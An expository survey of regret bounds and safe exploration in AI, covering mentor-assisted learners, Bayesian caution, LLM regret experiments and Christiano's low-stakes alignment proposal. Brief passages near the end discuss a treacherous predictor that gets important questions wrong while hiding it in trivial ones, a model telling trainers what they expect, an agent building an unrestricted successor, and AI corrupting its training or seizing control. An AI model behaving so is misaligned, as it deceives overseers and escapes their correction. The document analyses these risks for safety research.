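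The theorem doesn't specify when the agent will be destroyed, and this could take far longer than any real system would run. But it shows that careful engineering can't make this kind of exploration safe in the long run, because the danger follows from the guarantee itself. As a child, one of the three authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, so he had to accept that he might be missing something wonderful.

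### What the learner has to know beforehand

One objection is that a sensible agent doesn't need to do well in every computable world, and a designer can exclude worlds where the laws of physics change tomorrow. People who try a new food don't know whether they will like it, but they have good reason to believe it won't poison them. An agent with a reliable model of the world could likewise explore only where it is unsure of the reward but confident that it can recover.

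This is a fair reply to the theorem, but it depends on knowledge the agent didn't get by trial and error. Suppose the learner in Heaven or Hell has a reliable hint that one action has a 99% chance of leading to Heaven. Its expected regret is then T/100, which is much better than T/2 but still linear. For regret to be sublinear, the remaining doubt would have to go to zero as the horizon grows, and the learner can't reduce it by experience without taking one of the two actions.

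The knowledge must therefore cover actions the learner has never taken. It could be an exact list of forbidden actions. Plaut and colleagues cite earlier methods that start from such a list, and others that start from a policy known to be completely safe but need periodic resets. Yu and Heidt's map of where each action can lead would be enough to avoid irreversible steps if the map is correct and the agent always has a reversible alternative.

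A Bayesian agent, which has a prior over possible worlds and maximizes its expected reward, may decide that an experiment isn't worth doing. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a familiar action always pays 0.5. Another pays nothing at first but may start paying 1 at some unknown time, and the agent believes there is a 50% chance that it never will. Each later reward counts for 10% less than the one before. Trying the second action once at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if the agent tries it in round 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever pay falls to 1 in 103. Another attempt is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent should stop exploring. Stopping gives up any guarantee of eventual optimality, but it may protect the agent in a dangerous world.

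Whether the agent stops at the right point depends on its prior, and safe experience may never correct a bad one. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) constructs a "dogmatic prior" that gives a high probability to a world where any departure from some fixed policy leads to Hell. An agent with this prior follows the policy, however useless it is. While it does so, it sees no evidence against Hell, so its belief never changes. An agent with an overconfident prior may instead discover its error only after it has entered a trap.

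An agent that knows exactly where the traps are may still enter one if it cares too little about the future. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) notes that a policy that is optimal for discounted rewards can have linear regret when the environment doesn't allow recovery. For example, suppose an agent can get 0.5 per round forever, or 1 per round for ten rounds and then nothing. With the same 10% discount, the second option is worth 0.65 and the first only 0.5. The agent therefore knowingly enters the trap, and after the tenth round its regret grows by 0.5 per round.

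Kosoy argues that requiring prior knowledge is less restrictive than it sounds, because for any task that people can already do, somebody has the knowledge. Giving that knowledge to the program is difficult. Much of it is complex and partly intuitive, so nobody can write it all down as a formal specification. Kosoy therefore prefers to let the program consult a person while it learns.

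## Can asking for help or holding back restore the guarantee?

A learner facing Heaven or Hell needs only one answer from somebody who knows where each action leads. Plaut and colleagues model this as online learning. In each round the learner sees an input x and either acts or asks a mentor, a trusted supervisor who shows what they would do with that input. The payoff μₜ(x, a) of an action a is the chance of getting through the round without irreversible harm, so the chance of surviving to the end is again a product over rounds.

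The learner never sees these payoffs, so the mentor's answers are its only feedback. It aims for subconstant regret against the mentor while asking a sublinear number of questions.

To act safely without asking, the learner has to reuse old advice. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, meaning that advice for one input is nearly as good for a similar one. If m(x) is the mentor's action for x, then for all inputs x and x′,

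$$|\mu_t(x,m(x))-\mu_t(x,m(x'))|\le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

Suppose a program decides whether to release documents, its mentor is a security officer, and L = 1. If the officer withheld a document at distance 0.001 from the current one, then withholding the current one is at most 0.001 riskier than doing what the officer would do.

### Why a few questions are not enough

Even with local generalization, a learner that asks a sublinear number of questions can have regret close to 1 in the worst case, meaning that the mentor is certain to survive but the learner almost certainly won't. Plaut and colleagues prove this for inputs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, even if the learner knows L and all the inputs in advance.

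Their construction divides the range of inputs into equal sections, and a separate coin flip decides which of two actions is safe in each section. The safe action has a payoff of 1. The other action's payoff is 1 at the section's edges and falls toward the middle as steeply as L allows. Both actions are safe at the edges, so the next section can have a different safe action without violating local generalization. Asking about one section therefore gives no information about the others.

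Suppose L = 1 and the learner can ask 1,000 questions in a million rounds. With 10,000 sections, it asks no questions in at least 9,000 of them, so it has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. A wrong action has an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but about 450,000 of them add up to a risk of 11.25, so the chance of survival is about 1 in 77,000.

The number of sections must be between the number of questions and the number of rounds. With only 1,000 sections, the learner could ask about each one. With a million, the dips would be so shallow that even a learner that was wrong in every round would have at least a 61% chance of surviving.

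### Hedge with questions

This construction needs more and more complicated mentors as the horizon grows. Plaut and colleagues rule that out by assuming the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with finite Littlestone dimension d. Finite VC dimension is enough if the adversary is smoothed.

Their algorithm runs Hedge on a finite set of policies that represents the class. It asks the mentor for help at random with a fixed probability, and updates Hedge's weights only in those rounds. It also asks when the current input is unfamiliar. To check this, it finds the nearest stored input for which the mentor chose the action that Hedge now proposes. If that input is too far away, it asks the mentor and stores the answer.

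The random questions limit the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the risk of each mistake. With one-dimensional inputs and a million rounds, the learner makes about 100 mistakes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The distance limit is 0.0001, so with L = 1 the mistakes add at most 0.01 to the total risk. For n-dimensional inputs, the regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), up to logarithms.

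| Dimensions | Regret over a million rounds | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 250,000 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 720,000 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 970,000 |

With ten dimensions, the learner asks for help in most rounds and may still be 52 percentage points less likely to survive than the mentor. Reducing the regret to 0.01 would take about 10⁴² rounds. Language models represent text with hundreds or thousands of numbers, so the theorem guarantees practically nothing for such inputs over any realistic number of rounds.

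These are upper bounds, and another algorithm might do much better. They depend on the dimension of the representation in which local generalization holds, and the learner needs only distances in that representation. The bound would therefore be useful if a few features determined which documents were similar, but somebody would have to find a distance measure based on those features.

Questions about unfamiliar inputs usually become rarer as the learner stores more answers, but random questions don't. With one-dimensional inputs and a million rounds, the learner asks at random in about one round in ten throughout. This rate is lower only if the learner is designed for more rounds.

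### When actions change the world

In the model so far, the learner is compared with the mentor on the same inputs, and its only goal is to survive. In their follow-up on Markov decision processes (released in 2025, revised in 2026), Plaut and colleagues also require the learner to earn rewards in a world that its actions change. This world never resets and may have infinitely many states. Regret again includes the loss from entering a trap, but it is now measured against the mentor instead of the best policy.

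The proof has three steps, each of which reduces one problem to an easier one:

1. **From constant feedback to occasional questions.** Take a learner that normally sees the mentor's action in every round. Let it ask with probability k/T instead, and learn only from those answers. If its regret over k rounds was at most R(k), its regret over T rounds is now at most (T/k)R(k). For a class of Littlestone dimension d that contains the mentor's policy, R(k) is at most d. With d = 10 and 100,000 questions in a million rounds, this allows 100 mistakes on average.
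2. **From few mistakes to little danger.** Add the distance check with a limit of ε. Each mistake then adds at most Lε to the risk, so 100 mistakes add at most 100Lε.
3. **From little danger to high reward.** This step doesn't change the algorithm. The proof chooses payoffs that measure how much an action changes the probabilities of the next state. The learner never sees payoffs, so its guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, including this one. A total probability ρ of leaving the mentor's path can lose at most about ρT in rewards, so the regret in the Markov decision process is at most T + 1 times the regret from step 2.

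In the final theorem, the regret and the number of questions are both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to logarithms. For T = 1,000,000 rounds in n = 1 dimension, this is about 32,000, or 3% of the rounds. In n = 10 dimensions it is about 530,000, so the learner may lose more than half of the largest possible reward.

The theorem also requires local generalization for the transitions between states. Its regret is relative to the mentor, who may be far from optimal.

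### Asking when plausible hypotheses disagree

A learner can also decide when to ask for help without measuring distances. A Bayesian learner assigns probabilities to hypotheses about the world or the mentor, and asks when the plausible hypotheses imply different actions.

In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, each of N hypotheses describes both the environment and how an advisor behaves in it. The learner periodically picks a hypothesis at random, according to its current probability, and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, the learner checks whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take that action, and if so, it delegates the decision to the advisor. It also drops hypotheses that have become very unlikely, because even one of them could make it delegate forever.

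If the advisor takes an action that a hypothesis ruled out, the learner can eliminate that hypothesis. If the advisor keeps choosing other actions, hypotheses that predicted that action lose probability. Each delegation therefore provides information on average, and there is only a limited amount to learn about which of N hypotheses is correct.

Kosoy assumes that the true environment and advisor are among N hypotheses, that the advisor never enters a trap, and that in every state the advisor has at least some small probability of taking an action that is optimal in the long run. The learner can therefore become much better than its advisor. If it discounts the future so that about H rounds matter, its average regret is of order H^(−1/4), and it delegates to the advisor about H^(1/4) times. If H is a million, this gives an average regret of 3% and 32 delegations, ignoring all other factors.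 But the worst-case regret bound also contains a factor of N^(3/2), which is already 32 with ten hypotheses and makes the bound useless at that horizon.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows an infinite list of possible worlds. The agent takes the most probable worlds, in order, until their combined probability reaches β, then chooses the policy whose worst case across those worlds is best. To decide whether to ask for help, it samples a world and a model of the mentor from its beliefs. It defers to the mentor if the mentor would do better in the sampled world than the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, or if the agent's worst case is zero.

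This pessimism prevents disasters that nobody has described to the agent. Let E be such a disaster, and let the doomed world be identical to the real one until E happens, after which every reward is zero. As long as E hasn't happened, no evidence can distinguish the two worlds, so the ratio of their probabilities stays fixed. If β is high enough, the agent always takes the doomed world into account, so the worst case for any action that causes E is zero reward. It therefore chooses another action or defers.

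The probability that the agent ever causes E before the mentor does is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w},$$

where w is the prior probability of the real world and c_E is the doomed world's prior probability divided by w. If both are 1 in 1,000, keeping this risk below 1% requires β to be at least 99.999999%. The real world has to be on the agent's list, and E must be simple enough that the list also includes the doomed world.

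Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that its probability of asking goes to zero. They give no rate for either result. The agent may do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor flips a coin between an action worth 1 and an action worth ½, the agent takes the better action more than half the time in the long run.

An agent that only copies its mentor doesn't need a model of the world. The imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) keeps a set of plausible models of its human mentor. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, and asks the mentor with the remaining probability. If one model predicts that the mentor will release the document with probability 0.7 and withhold it otherwise, and another puts the probability of release at 0.6,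 the imitator releases it with probability 0.6, withholds it with probability 0.3 and asks with probability 0.1.

They prove that the probability of asking goes to zero, and that events that are extremely unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the imitator. But the bounds are very weak. Suppose there are two actions, the true model starts with half the prior probability, and the imitator ignores models whose probability is less than 1% of the combined probability of those at least as likely. Over 1,000 rounds, the second bound is below 1 only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is less than about e^(−49,000).

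In a small simulation, the imitator did far better than these bounds suggest. It recommended restaurants to clients who would leave if the recommendations clearly didn't match their tastes. With about half a million possible demonstrators, it asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 rounds, and no client left in 20 runs. The true demonstrator was among these possibilities, which Cohen and colleagues admit is unrealistic in many settings.

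### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gets similar caution from an agent that simply maximizes expected reward. All real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a reward of −L, where L is large. Once the agent consistently gets good rewards, it can gain little by trying something new and, according to its prior, could lose a great deal.

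The agent hands control to a mentor whenever the best expected value it can achieve, averaged over future rounds, falls to −1 or below. If it assigns probability p to permanent rewards of −L starting now, this value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. With L = 1,999, a probability of 1 in 1,000 is enough to make it defer. The agent also follows a mentor at random times, less and less often, to learn what the mentors can do. In all but about T^(2/3) of the first T rounds, it does at least nearly as well as its best mentor.

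The prior covers every environment that a program could simulate, in a broad sense, and gives more probability to those with shorter programs. It therefore includes worlds in which some simple event triggers rewards of −L forever. If a program of K bits can recognize an event, and L is at least 2ᴷ times a constant, the agent never causes that event before a mentor does. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's condition on β, this condition on L doesn't depend on how much probability the prior gave the real environment.

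For an event that takes 100 bits to describe, L must be about 10³⁰ times the constant. The bound on the expected number of times the agent defers for safety also grows in proportion to L, so the bound can't show that such an agent would ever act on its own in practice. Nobody can compute the exact agent, either. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent avoids beneficial new events along with harmful ones, and that it might build a successor without the same restrictions, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

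All four Bayesian methods assume that the truth has positive prior probability. This is easier to accept if the prior covers all computable worlds, but no computer can work with the whole list. A short list is practical but may well leave out the truth, and then none of these theorems apply.

### Holding back without a mentor

A learner can't always get help, because there may be too many AI systems for each to have a supervisor, or help may arrive too late. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies a learner that can abstain instead of asking for help. In each round it either does nothing, for a reward of 0, or follows an existing policy, for a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The policy works well on one familiar input, and its rewards on any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between them.

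If every input is at distance T from the familiar one, the learner can't achieve sublinear regret. The policy might always earn 1 or always earn 1 − LT. A learner that never tries the policy loses T in the first case, while a single attempt loses LT − 1 in the second. The learner can't find out which case it is in without risking that loss.

If the inputs are i.i.d. from a fixed distribution, sublinear regret is possible. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm always abstains at distances beyond about ln T, or 14 for a million rounds. It divides the region inside that limit into small cubes, and uses the policy in each one until the results show that it does harm there. In n dimensions, the regret is of order

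$$T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}}(\ln T)^{n+1}+T\,q,$$

where q is the probability that an input lies beyond the limit. Even with one dimension and q = 0, this is less than T only after about 24 million rounds, taking the constants to be 1. Until then, the bound is no better than the one for always abstaining.

The learner still learns from harm, and within the limit it can lose up to about L ln T in a single round, which is small compared with a long enough horizon. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no loss in their model is irreparable for every horizon, so the result doesn't cover a trap that the learner can never leave. Abstaining must also be safe, as it usually is when a program withholds a document but not when a car stops steering on a motorway.

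### Are the mentor and the distance measure reliable?

The comparator here is the mentor, so low regret offers no protection if the mentor is unsafe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application altogether if it has no mentor who is almost always safe.

The mentor must also be safe in the situations where the learner asks for help. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that each mentor has to start from the situation that other policies have left. A careful driver who would never enter a bend too fast may not know what to do when a program hands over the car halfway through a bend, already going too fast.

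It matters whether the mentor chooses actions or only vetoes them. Cohen and Hutter warn that a supervisor may fail to recognize a dangerous plan, even one too complicated for the supervisor to carry out by accident. In most of the methods above, the learner therefore asks what the mentor would do rather than whether its own plan is safe.

Some learners can correct an expert's mistakes. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) studies a learner that incurs a penalty for each question it asks an expert and learns how to respond to the answers. In its regret bound, the uncertainty about risk after a query depends on the number of queries, not on the total number of rounds. But to correct mistakes, a learner needs other evidence of which answers were wrong, and when harm is irreversible, that evidence may come too late.

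The distance measure can fail without warning. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, two spots on an X-ray measuring 3 and 3.1 millimetres usually carry similar cancer risks, but if the risk rises sharply above 3 millimetres, a measure based on size alone wrongly treats them as alike. In text, adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction while barely changing most simple measures of similarity. The learner then acts on advice for the wrong case and has no reason to ask for help. Plaut and colleagues compare their assumption to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build.

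Asking for help also takes time and money. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) considers a learner that pays for each call to an expert and has to find the boundary between two labels. An adversary that keeps halving the interval of possible boundaries leaves the learner with a 50% chance of error whenever it answers without help. The learner therefore has to pay or guess in every round, and its regret grows linearly with the number of rounds. The adversary's inputs get closer and closer together, so the later mistakes would carry little risk under local generalization, but this model penalizes them as much as the early ones.

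All the mentor models also assume that the situation doesn't change before the mentor answers. That is reasonable for a document review, where a security officer can take an hour. But a supervisor who takes two seconds to respond can't help a car that has to brake within one, so the car needs a fallback action that is safe without advice.

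## Do neural networks and language models learn with low regret?

Engineers train neural networks with gradient descent, but the regret bound for online gradient descent requires convex losses, and the losses of neural networks aren't convex. For example, suppose a tiny network has two parameters, a and b, and predicts their product. The correct answer is always 1, and the loss is (ab − 1)². The settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have zero loss, but the point halfway between them, (0, 0), has a loss of 1, so the loss isn't convex. The gradient at (0, 0) is zero, so a learner that starts there never moves, and its regret after T rounds is T.

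The convex proof works because each step brings the learner closer to any comparator that is doing better. Here (1, 1) does better in every round, but the step has length zero. Engineers avoid this particular problem by starting from random parameters, and large networks usually train well. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects them to behave roughly as if a regret bound held, but this has not been proved.

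### What can still be proved

The bound survives approximately if the network's output is almost linear in its parameters. Convexity guarantees that gₜ·(xₜ − u) is at least ℓₜ(xₜ) − ℓₜ(u). If this fails by at most ε in each round, the same proof gives

$$\text{Regret}_T\;\le\;DL\sqrt T+\varepsilon T.$$

Very wide networks can meet this condition while their parameters stay close to their starting values. But the comparator must also be close to those values, so the guarantee doesn't bound regret against better networks further away.

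Hedge avoids the problem by treating whole networks as experts. Its proof uses only their losses, so their internal structure doesn't matter. With ten finished models and 10,000 requests, Hedge makes, on average, at most 107 more errors than the best of the ten.

*Where Should Learning Live?* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to systems that repeatedly choose among ready-made combinations of a prompt and model parameters. In a test with Qwen3.5-9B on database queries, choosing only among prompts gave lower regret than choosing among prompts and parameters together, but it led to more failures because the list of prompts left out the strongest combinations.

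Earlier choices can also matter. A coding agent inherits whatever code the previous combination left behind, so the relevant measure is policy regret. No selector can keep it low if the effects of a choice can last forever, but if they last at most m rounds, it helps to switch rarely. The version of Hedge that Kim and colleagues use keeps its current combination with probability e^(−η × loss) and otherwise draws again. With N combinations and the best η, its policy regret is at most

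$$2\sqrt{\ln N\left(\tfrac T8+m(T-1)\right)}.$$

For ten combinations, 10,000 rounds and m = 5, this is 687, and the selector redraws at most about 67 times on average. But after each round it needs the loss that every combination would have incurred if it had run from the start. In practice, that could mean running ten copies of the agent, each with its own workspace.

### Measured regret

In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured language models' regret directly. They gave models the losses of two actions in all earlier rounds and asked for the probability of choosing each action next. They tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two open models, all of which newer models have since replaced. Regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, T, in most tests, which included random losses, steady trends and repeated games. GPT-4 sometimes did better than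 standard no-regret algorithms.

In runs of 500 rounds, GPT-4o received only each action's total loss so far. On uniformly random losses, its regret grew roughly like T^0.85, compared with T^0.60 for a tuned version of Hedge. At those rates, halving the average regret takes about 100 times as many rounds for GPT-4o and six times as many for Hedge.

GPT-4 predicted the alternating losses that defeat a learner that always picks the best action so far. But when Park and colleagues added noise to the pattern, they could not rule out linear regret for GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo. They also could not rule it out for either model when an adversary assigned a loss of 10 to whichever action the model favoured and 0 to the other. Against this adversary, a model that puts 90% on one of the two actions each round loses 9 per round, while the better fixed action loses at most 5 on average.

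*Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) reports failures on an even simpler task. Three actions always give rewards of 75, 50 and 25, and the model sees only the reward for the action it takes, so trying each action once is enough to find the best. The actions have names, and in the misleading version the worst is called "Highest" and the best "Lowest". The table shows regret on a scale from 0 (always choosing the best action) to 1 (always choosing the worst).

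| Learner | Random names | Helpful ranks | Misleading ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| UCB1, a classical algorithm | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

UCB1 uses only the numbers, so misleading names can't affect it. In the clothes recommendation task, OLMo's regret with misleading ranks was 1.00, so it chose the worst action almost every time. *LLMs Are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2026) describes a related "knowing-doing gap", where a model fails to act on knowledge it has.

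None of the three language models in the table is among the strongest today. *CrashGym* (2026) tests newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and a model called Sol, but it measures regret per decision in simulated market crashes, not how regret grows over a sequence. GPT-5.5 chose the best action in 31 of 48 cases from observation alone, and in 45 when it could run experiments first. Sol chose the best action in 37 and 42 cases, respectively.

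Low regret in such tests doesn't rule out a sequence that forces high regret. For yes-or-no questions, such a sequence exists if the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, because the model is then a deterministic learner.

### Training and guarding a model for low regret

In *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents*, Park, Chen and colleagues (2025) have a model attempt a decision task several times, fine-tune it on the attempts with the lowest regret, and repeat. This training improved decisions in several models, including GPT-4o mini, which is now also outdated.

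Park and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model*, analyse a toy language model with a single attention layer, trained to minimise its squared regret on random losses. They prove that at one setting of the parameters, the gradient is zero and the model computes exactly the probabilities of Hedge with a learning rate of order 1/√T. Training would stay at this setting if it got there, but the theorem does not show that it does.

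A designer can instead add a guard to an existing model. Mohri, Sanford and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization*, pair a model that predicts an opponent's next move with a player who chooses replies at random, favouring those that do well against the prediction. In each round, the guard compares the player's record with the one Hedge would have had, and switches to Hedge permanently if the player falls too far behind.

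For a yes-or-no prediction task with 10,000 rounds, one possible threshold lets the model's error rate be about 13 percentage points above Hedge's by the end. If the moves come from the distribution the model has learned, this threshold gives a false alarm with probability at most 1 in 5,000. The worst-case guarantee is much weaker, because the model can make about 1,300 more errors than Hedge before the guard reacts.

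The guard needs the whole history, but a language model can use only a limited number of recent tokens. Mohri and colleagues prove that some models with a limited window cannot be given low regret without enlarging the window or substantially changing their behavior. With Δ extra tokens of context, average regret of order 1/√Δ is possible, up to logarithmic factors. They also trained a small transformer to imitate the guarded model on sequences of 1,024 bits. It had vanishing regret on all eight test sources and did as well as the original model on the kind of data the original was trained for.

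### Learning from chains of reasoning

Language models often write out many steps before they answer. Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026), in *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ask whether a learner makes fewer mistakes if it sees those steps. In their model, an unknown rule from a class of Littlestone dimension d adds tokens to a question one at a time, and the M-th added token is the answer. After predicting each answer, the learner sees either the whole correct chain or only the answer.

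If the learner sees the whole chain, it can keep its mistakes to at most d, however long the chains are. It can generate its own chain with the Standard Optimal Algorithm and, if its answer is wrong, find the first token where its chain differs from the correct one. The chains match before that token, so the difference is an ordinary mistake in predicting the next token, and the algorithm makes at most d of these.

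If the learner sees only the answer, it can't identify which step went wrong. The best bound is of order d log(dM), and for some classes the factor log M is unavoidable. With d = 10 and M = 1,000 steps, this is about 130 mistakes instead of 10, ignoring constants. But for rules that compare a weighted sum of the last n tokens with a cutoff, the number of mistakes is of order n² with either kind of feedback.

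These theorems are far from practice. They assume that one fixed rule from a known class produces every correct answer, their optimal learner isn't gradient descent, and nobody knows the dimension of a large network.

### Learned checkers

A second model can check each step of the reasoning. It makes a soundness error when it accepts a wrong step and a completeness error when it rejects a correct one. Soundness errors are often worse, because later steps build on the wrong step, whereas after a completeness error the first model only has to try again.

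*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) limits how many soundness errors (accepting a wrong step) a checker may make, and determines the smallest total number of errors the checker can guarantee within that limit. Allowing one more soundness error can greatly reduce that total. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 types of step is invalid. A checker that may never accept a wrong step has to reject each type until it learns that the type is valid, so an adversary can force 999 completeness errors (rejecting a valid step). A checker that is allowed one soundness error can accept everything until it meets the invalid type, and makes one error in total.

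A checker can make a weak generator reliable. If each attempted step is correct with probability 10%, the chance of 20 correct steps in a row is 10⁻²⁰. With a perfect checker and up to 100 attempts at each step, that chance rises above 99.9%. If the checker is learned, how often it accepts a wrong chain depends on its soundness errors, the cases where it accepts a wrong step.

The guarantee covers chains that change in response to the checker, which a statistical guarantee for a fixed distribution would not. But it requires that some checker in the class always agree with a human expert, who normally has to find the first faulty step in each training example. Like any mistake bound, it also doesn't limit when the errors occur.

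### Generating only valid text

*No-Regret Language Generation* (Li, Raman and Tewari, 2026) studies a generator whose goal is to produce only valid strings, such as true statements. In each round, it outputs a string that has not yet appeared as an example, then receives a new valid example. It is never told whether its own output was valid.

If the set of valid strings belongs to a class of Littlestone dimension d, the generator can keep its invalid outputs over T rounds to order d log(1 + T/d), which is the best possible for some classes. With d = 10 and a million rounds, the bound is about 166, ignoring constants, whereas a learner that predicts labels and sees the correct ones makes at most 10 mistakes. If the examples may be invalid, the regret, which compares the number of invalid outputs with the number of invalid examples, is of order √(dT log(1 + T/d)).

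The generator doesn't respond to prompts, and it can repeat one string until that string appears as an example. The bound therefore limits false output but doesn't require the output to be useful or varied.

### Regret algorithms inside training

Some training systems already use regret algorithms to choose their data. *Online Data Selection for Instruction Tuning via Gaussian Processes* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses Fixed Share to choose examples for fine-tuning. The experts are random scoring rules that give similar scores to similar examples. In each step, the method picks a rule, draws a batch that favours high scores, and trains the model on it. It then measures how useful each example was, for instance by how closely the example's gradient matches the gradient on validation data. Rules that ranked the examples well gain weight.

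Fixed Share suits choosing training examples because the most useful ones change as the model learns. On three datasets, the method did better than earlier ones such as GREATS, which picks the best examples from a random batch. *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (2026) similarly adjusts how often training draws on each data source and improves results on the source where the model does worst.

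The regret bound for Fixed Share covers how well the rules rank examples, not how good the trained model is. It also scores every rule on the batches the method chose, although another rule would have led to different batches and a different model. Wang and colleagues don't know how often the best rule will change, so they tune the learning rate and the sharing rate by experiment instead of using the theorem's values.

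Stronger results about the trained model need stronger assumptions. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Online Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) studies training on human preferences, where annotators repeatedly choose the best of several responses and the developer updates the model to match. Kang counts regret only when the learned scores rank the wrong response first, and proves that total regret stays below a constant however long training continues. The proof assumes that the best response always beats the others by a fixed margin and that the prompts are i.i.d., which excludes users who change their prompts in response to the model.

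### What a developer could certify today

A developer could certify a small program that chooses among models. If a company runs several frozen models on every request and a reviewer supplies the correct labels, Hedge's bound holds for the program, even if attackers choose the requests. If the reviewer grades only the answer the service used, Exp3's weaker bound applies. The company could also put a guard like Mohri and colleagues' around a network that is still training. Ordinary programs like these can keep running totals for as long as necessary, so they aren't limited by a context window.

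An auditor could check the code of such a selector or guard and confirm that attackers can't predict its random numbers. The certificate wouldn't cover the networks themselves, so the company would still need to test how often the best model is wrong.

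## How have regret bounds been proposed for making AI systems safe?

A certified selector picks well among models but doesn't make the models themselves safe. Proposals to use regret bounds for that purpose go back to at least 2015, when Paul Christiano described the idea in Arbital's *Online guarantees and AI control*. He wanted to judge safety schemes before anyone had built the AI they need. Many such schemes start from a system that "predicts well", so the first step is to define that phrase exactly.

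Christiano prefers a regret bound to a statistical guarantee because data collected after deployment rarely come from the training distribution. The comparator class could contain every strategy a living person could carry out. People also learn from unlabelled examples, so a predictor that performs about as well as people do must in effect learn from them too.

Such a predictor can still be dangerous, because it can get every important question wrong and make up for it by predicting trivial details that look random to people. Christiano suggests adding simple modifications of the predictor to the class, such as a person who consults it but decides the important questions alone. That team would do better than the treacherous predictor, which would then have regret. Christiano finds this remedy unsatisfying. It only reduces the problem, because a predictor with low regret against the team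 may still get as many important questions wrong as the new bound allows.

Christiano also doubts that a predictor trained on questions with known answers will correctly answer questions without them. It may learn to give the answer its trainers would give, which looks the same in training. Nobody can test for the difference on the other questions, because their correct answers are unknown.

### The low-stakes setting

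In 2021 Christiano proposed to work first on problems where no single question is important. In a low-stakes setting, no small number of decisions can do much harm, so only the average quality of many decisions matters. The formal version uses three quantities:

- Uₜ(y) is the expected total utility if the system outputs y in round t and an aligned model, one that does what its designers want, takes over afterwards.
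- r is the largest difference that a single output can make to Uₜ.
- k is the retraining delay, the number of rounds before the system can learn from a decision.

The goal is a total utility within order

$$r\,k\,\sqrt T$$

of what an aligned model would achieve over T rounds.

Suppose an AI system orders stock for a supermarket chain. The worst possible order wastes $100 of food, and the system places 100 more orders before it can learn from the result. Ignoring constants, the goal for a million orders is to lose at most $10 million compared with an aligned system, or $10 per order. For 100 million orders, the limit falls to $1 per order. If the delay were 10,000 orders, the limit for a million orders would be $1 billion, ten times as much as the system could lose by making the worst choice every time. A large r has the same effect. In Heaven or Hell, the first choice decides the reward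 in all T rounds, so r is about T and any system would meet the goal.

The chain's engineers can rely on retraining instead of proving in advance that the ordering system will handle unfamiliar inputs. When a heatwave changes what people buy, the system orders badly until it has trained on the new sales. The chain can afford this because each bad order costs little and the delay is short.

The definition of Uₜ also deals with decisions that affect the future. Imagine that an aligned model takes over from the system after some number of rounds. Moving the takeover one round later changes the expected total by the difference between two outputs in that round. Adding up these changes, from an immediate takeover to none at all, gives

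$$\text{aligned total}-\text{actual total}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E\big[U_t(y^*_t)-U_t(y_t)\big],$$

where yₜ is the system's output and y\*ₜ is the aligned model's output in the same situation. The right side has the form of ordinary regret, while the left side includes every later consequence, as policy regret does.

For the filter with a lenient and a strict setting, ordinary losses favoured the lenient setting because the attacks it attracts came a day later. Under Uₜ, a lenient day loses 0.5 through the next day's attacks and a strict day loses only 0.2, so a learner trained on Uₜ would choose the strict setting. But somebody has to work out these values, which depend on effects that haven't happened yet.

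If the losses were convex and the aligned comparator were fixed, gradient descent would reach the goal. Christiano expects roughly the same for neural networks, whose losses aren't convex, but has no proof.

### Are the stakes low, and who keeps the score?

The low-stakes setting requires that no AI system can quickly corrupt its own training or take control away from people. Christiano doesn't expect this to hold for the most powerful systems, and presents the setting as an easier problem to solve as a step toward solving the full one. One advantage is that the requirement is about the world rather than the AI, so a designer can't meet it by assuming the AI behaves well. If the training method creates an opportunity for disaster, the setting is no longer low-stakes.

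A harder objection is that nobody can compute Uₜ. It may take years to learn whether a research plan was good, far longer than any useful retraining delay. Christiano's fallback is to match the aligned model in expectation, given what one could reasonably believe at the time. This is sensible, but it gives up the guarantee for every sequence that made regret bounds attractive.

Critics add that the training signal still has to generalise. The system can adapt to a new situation only if its supervisors already judge that situation correctly, so much of the difficulty of generalising moves from the model to its supervisors.

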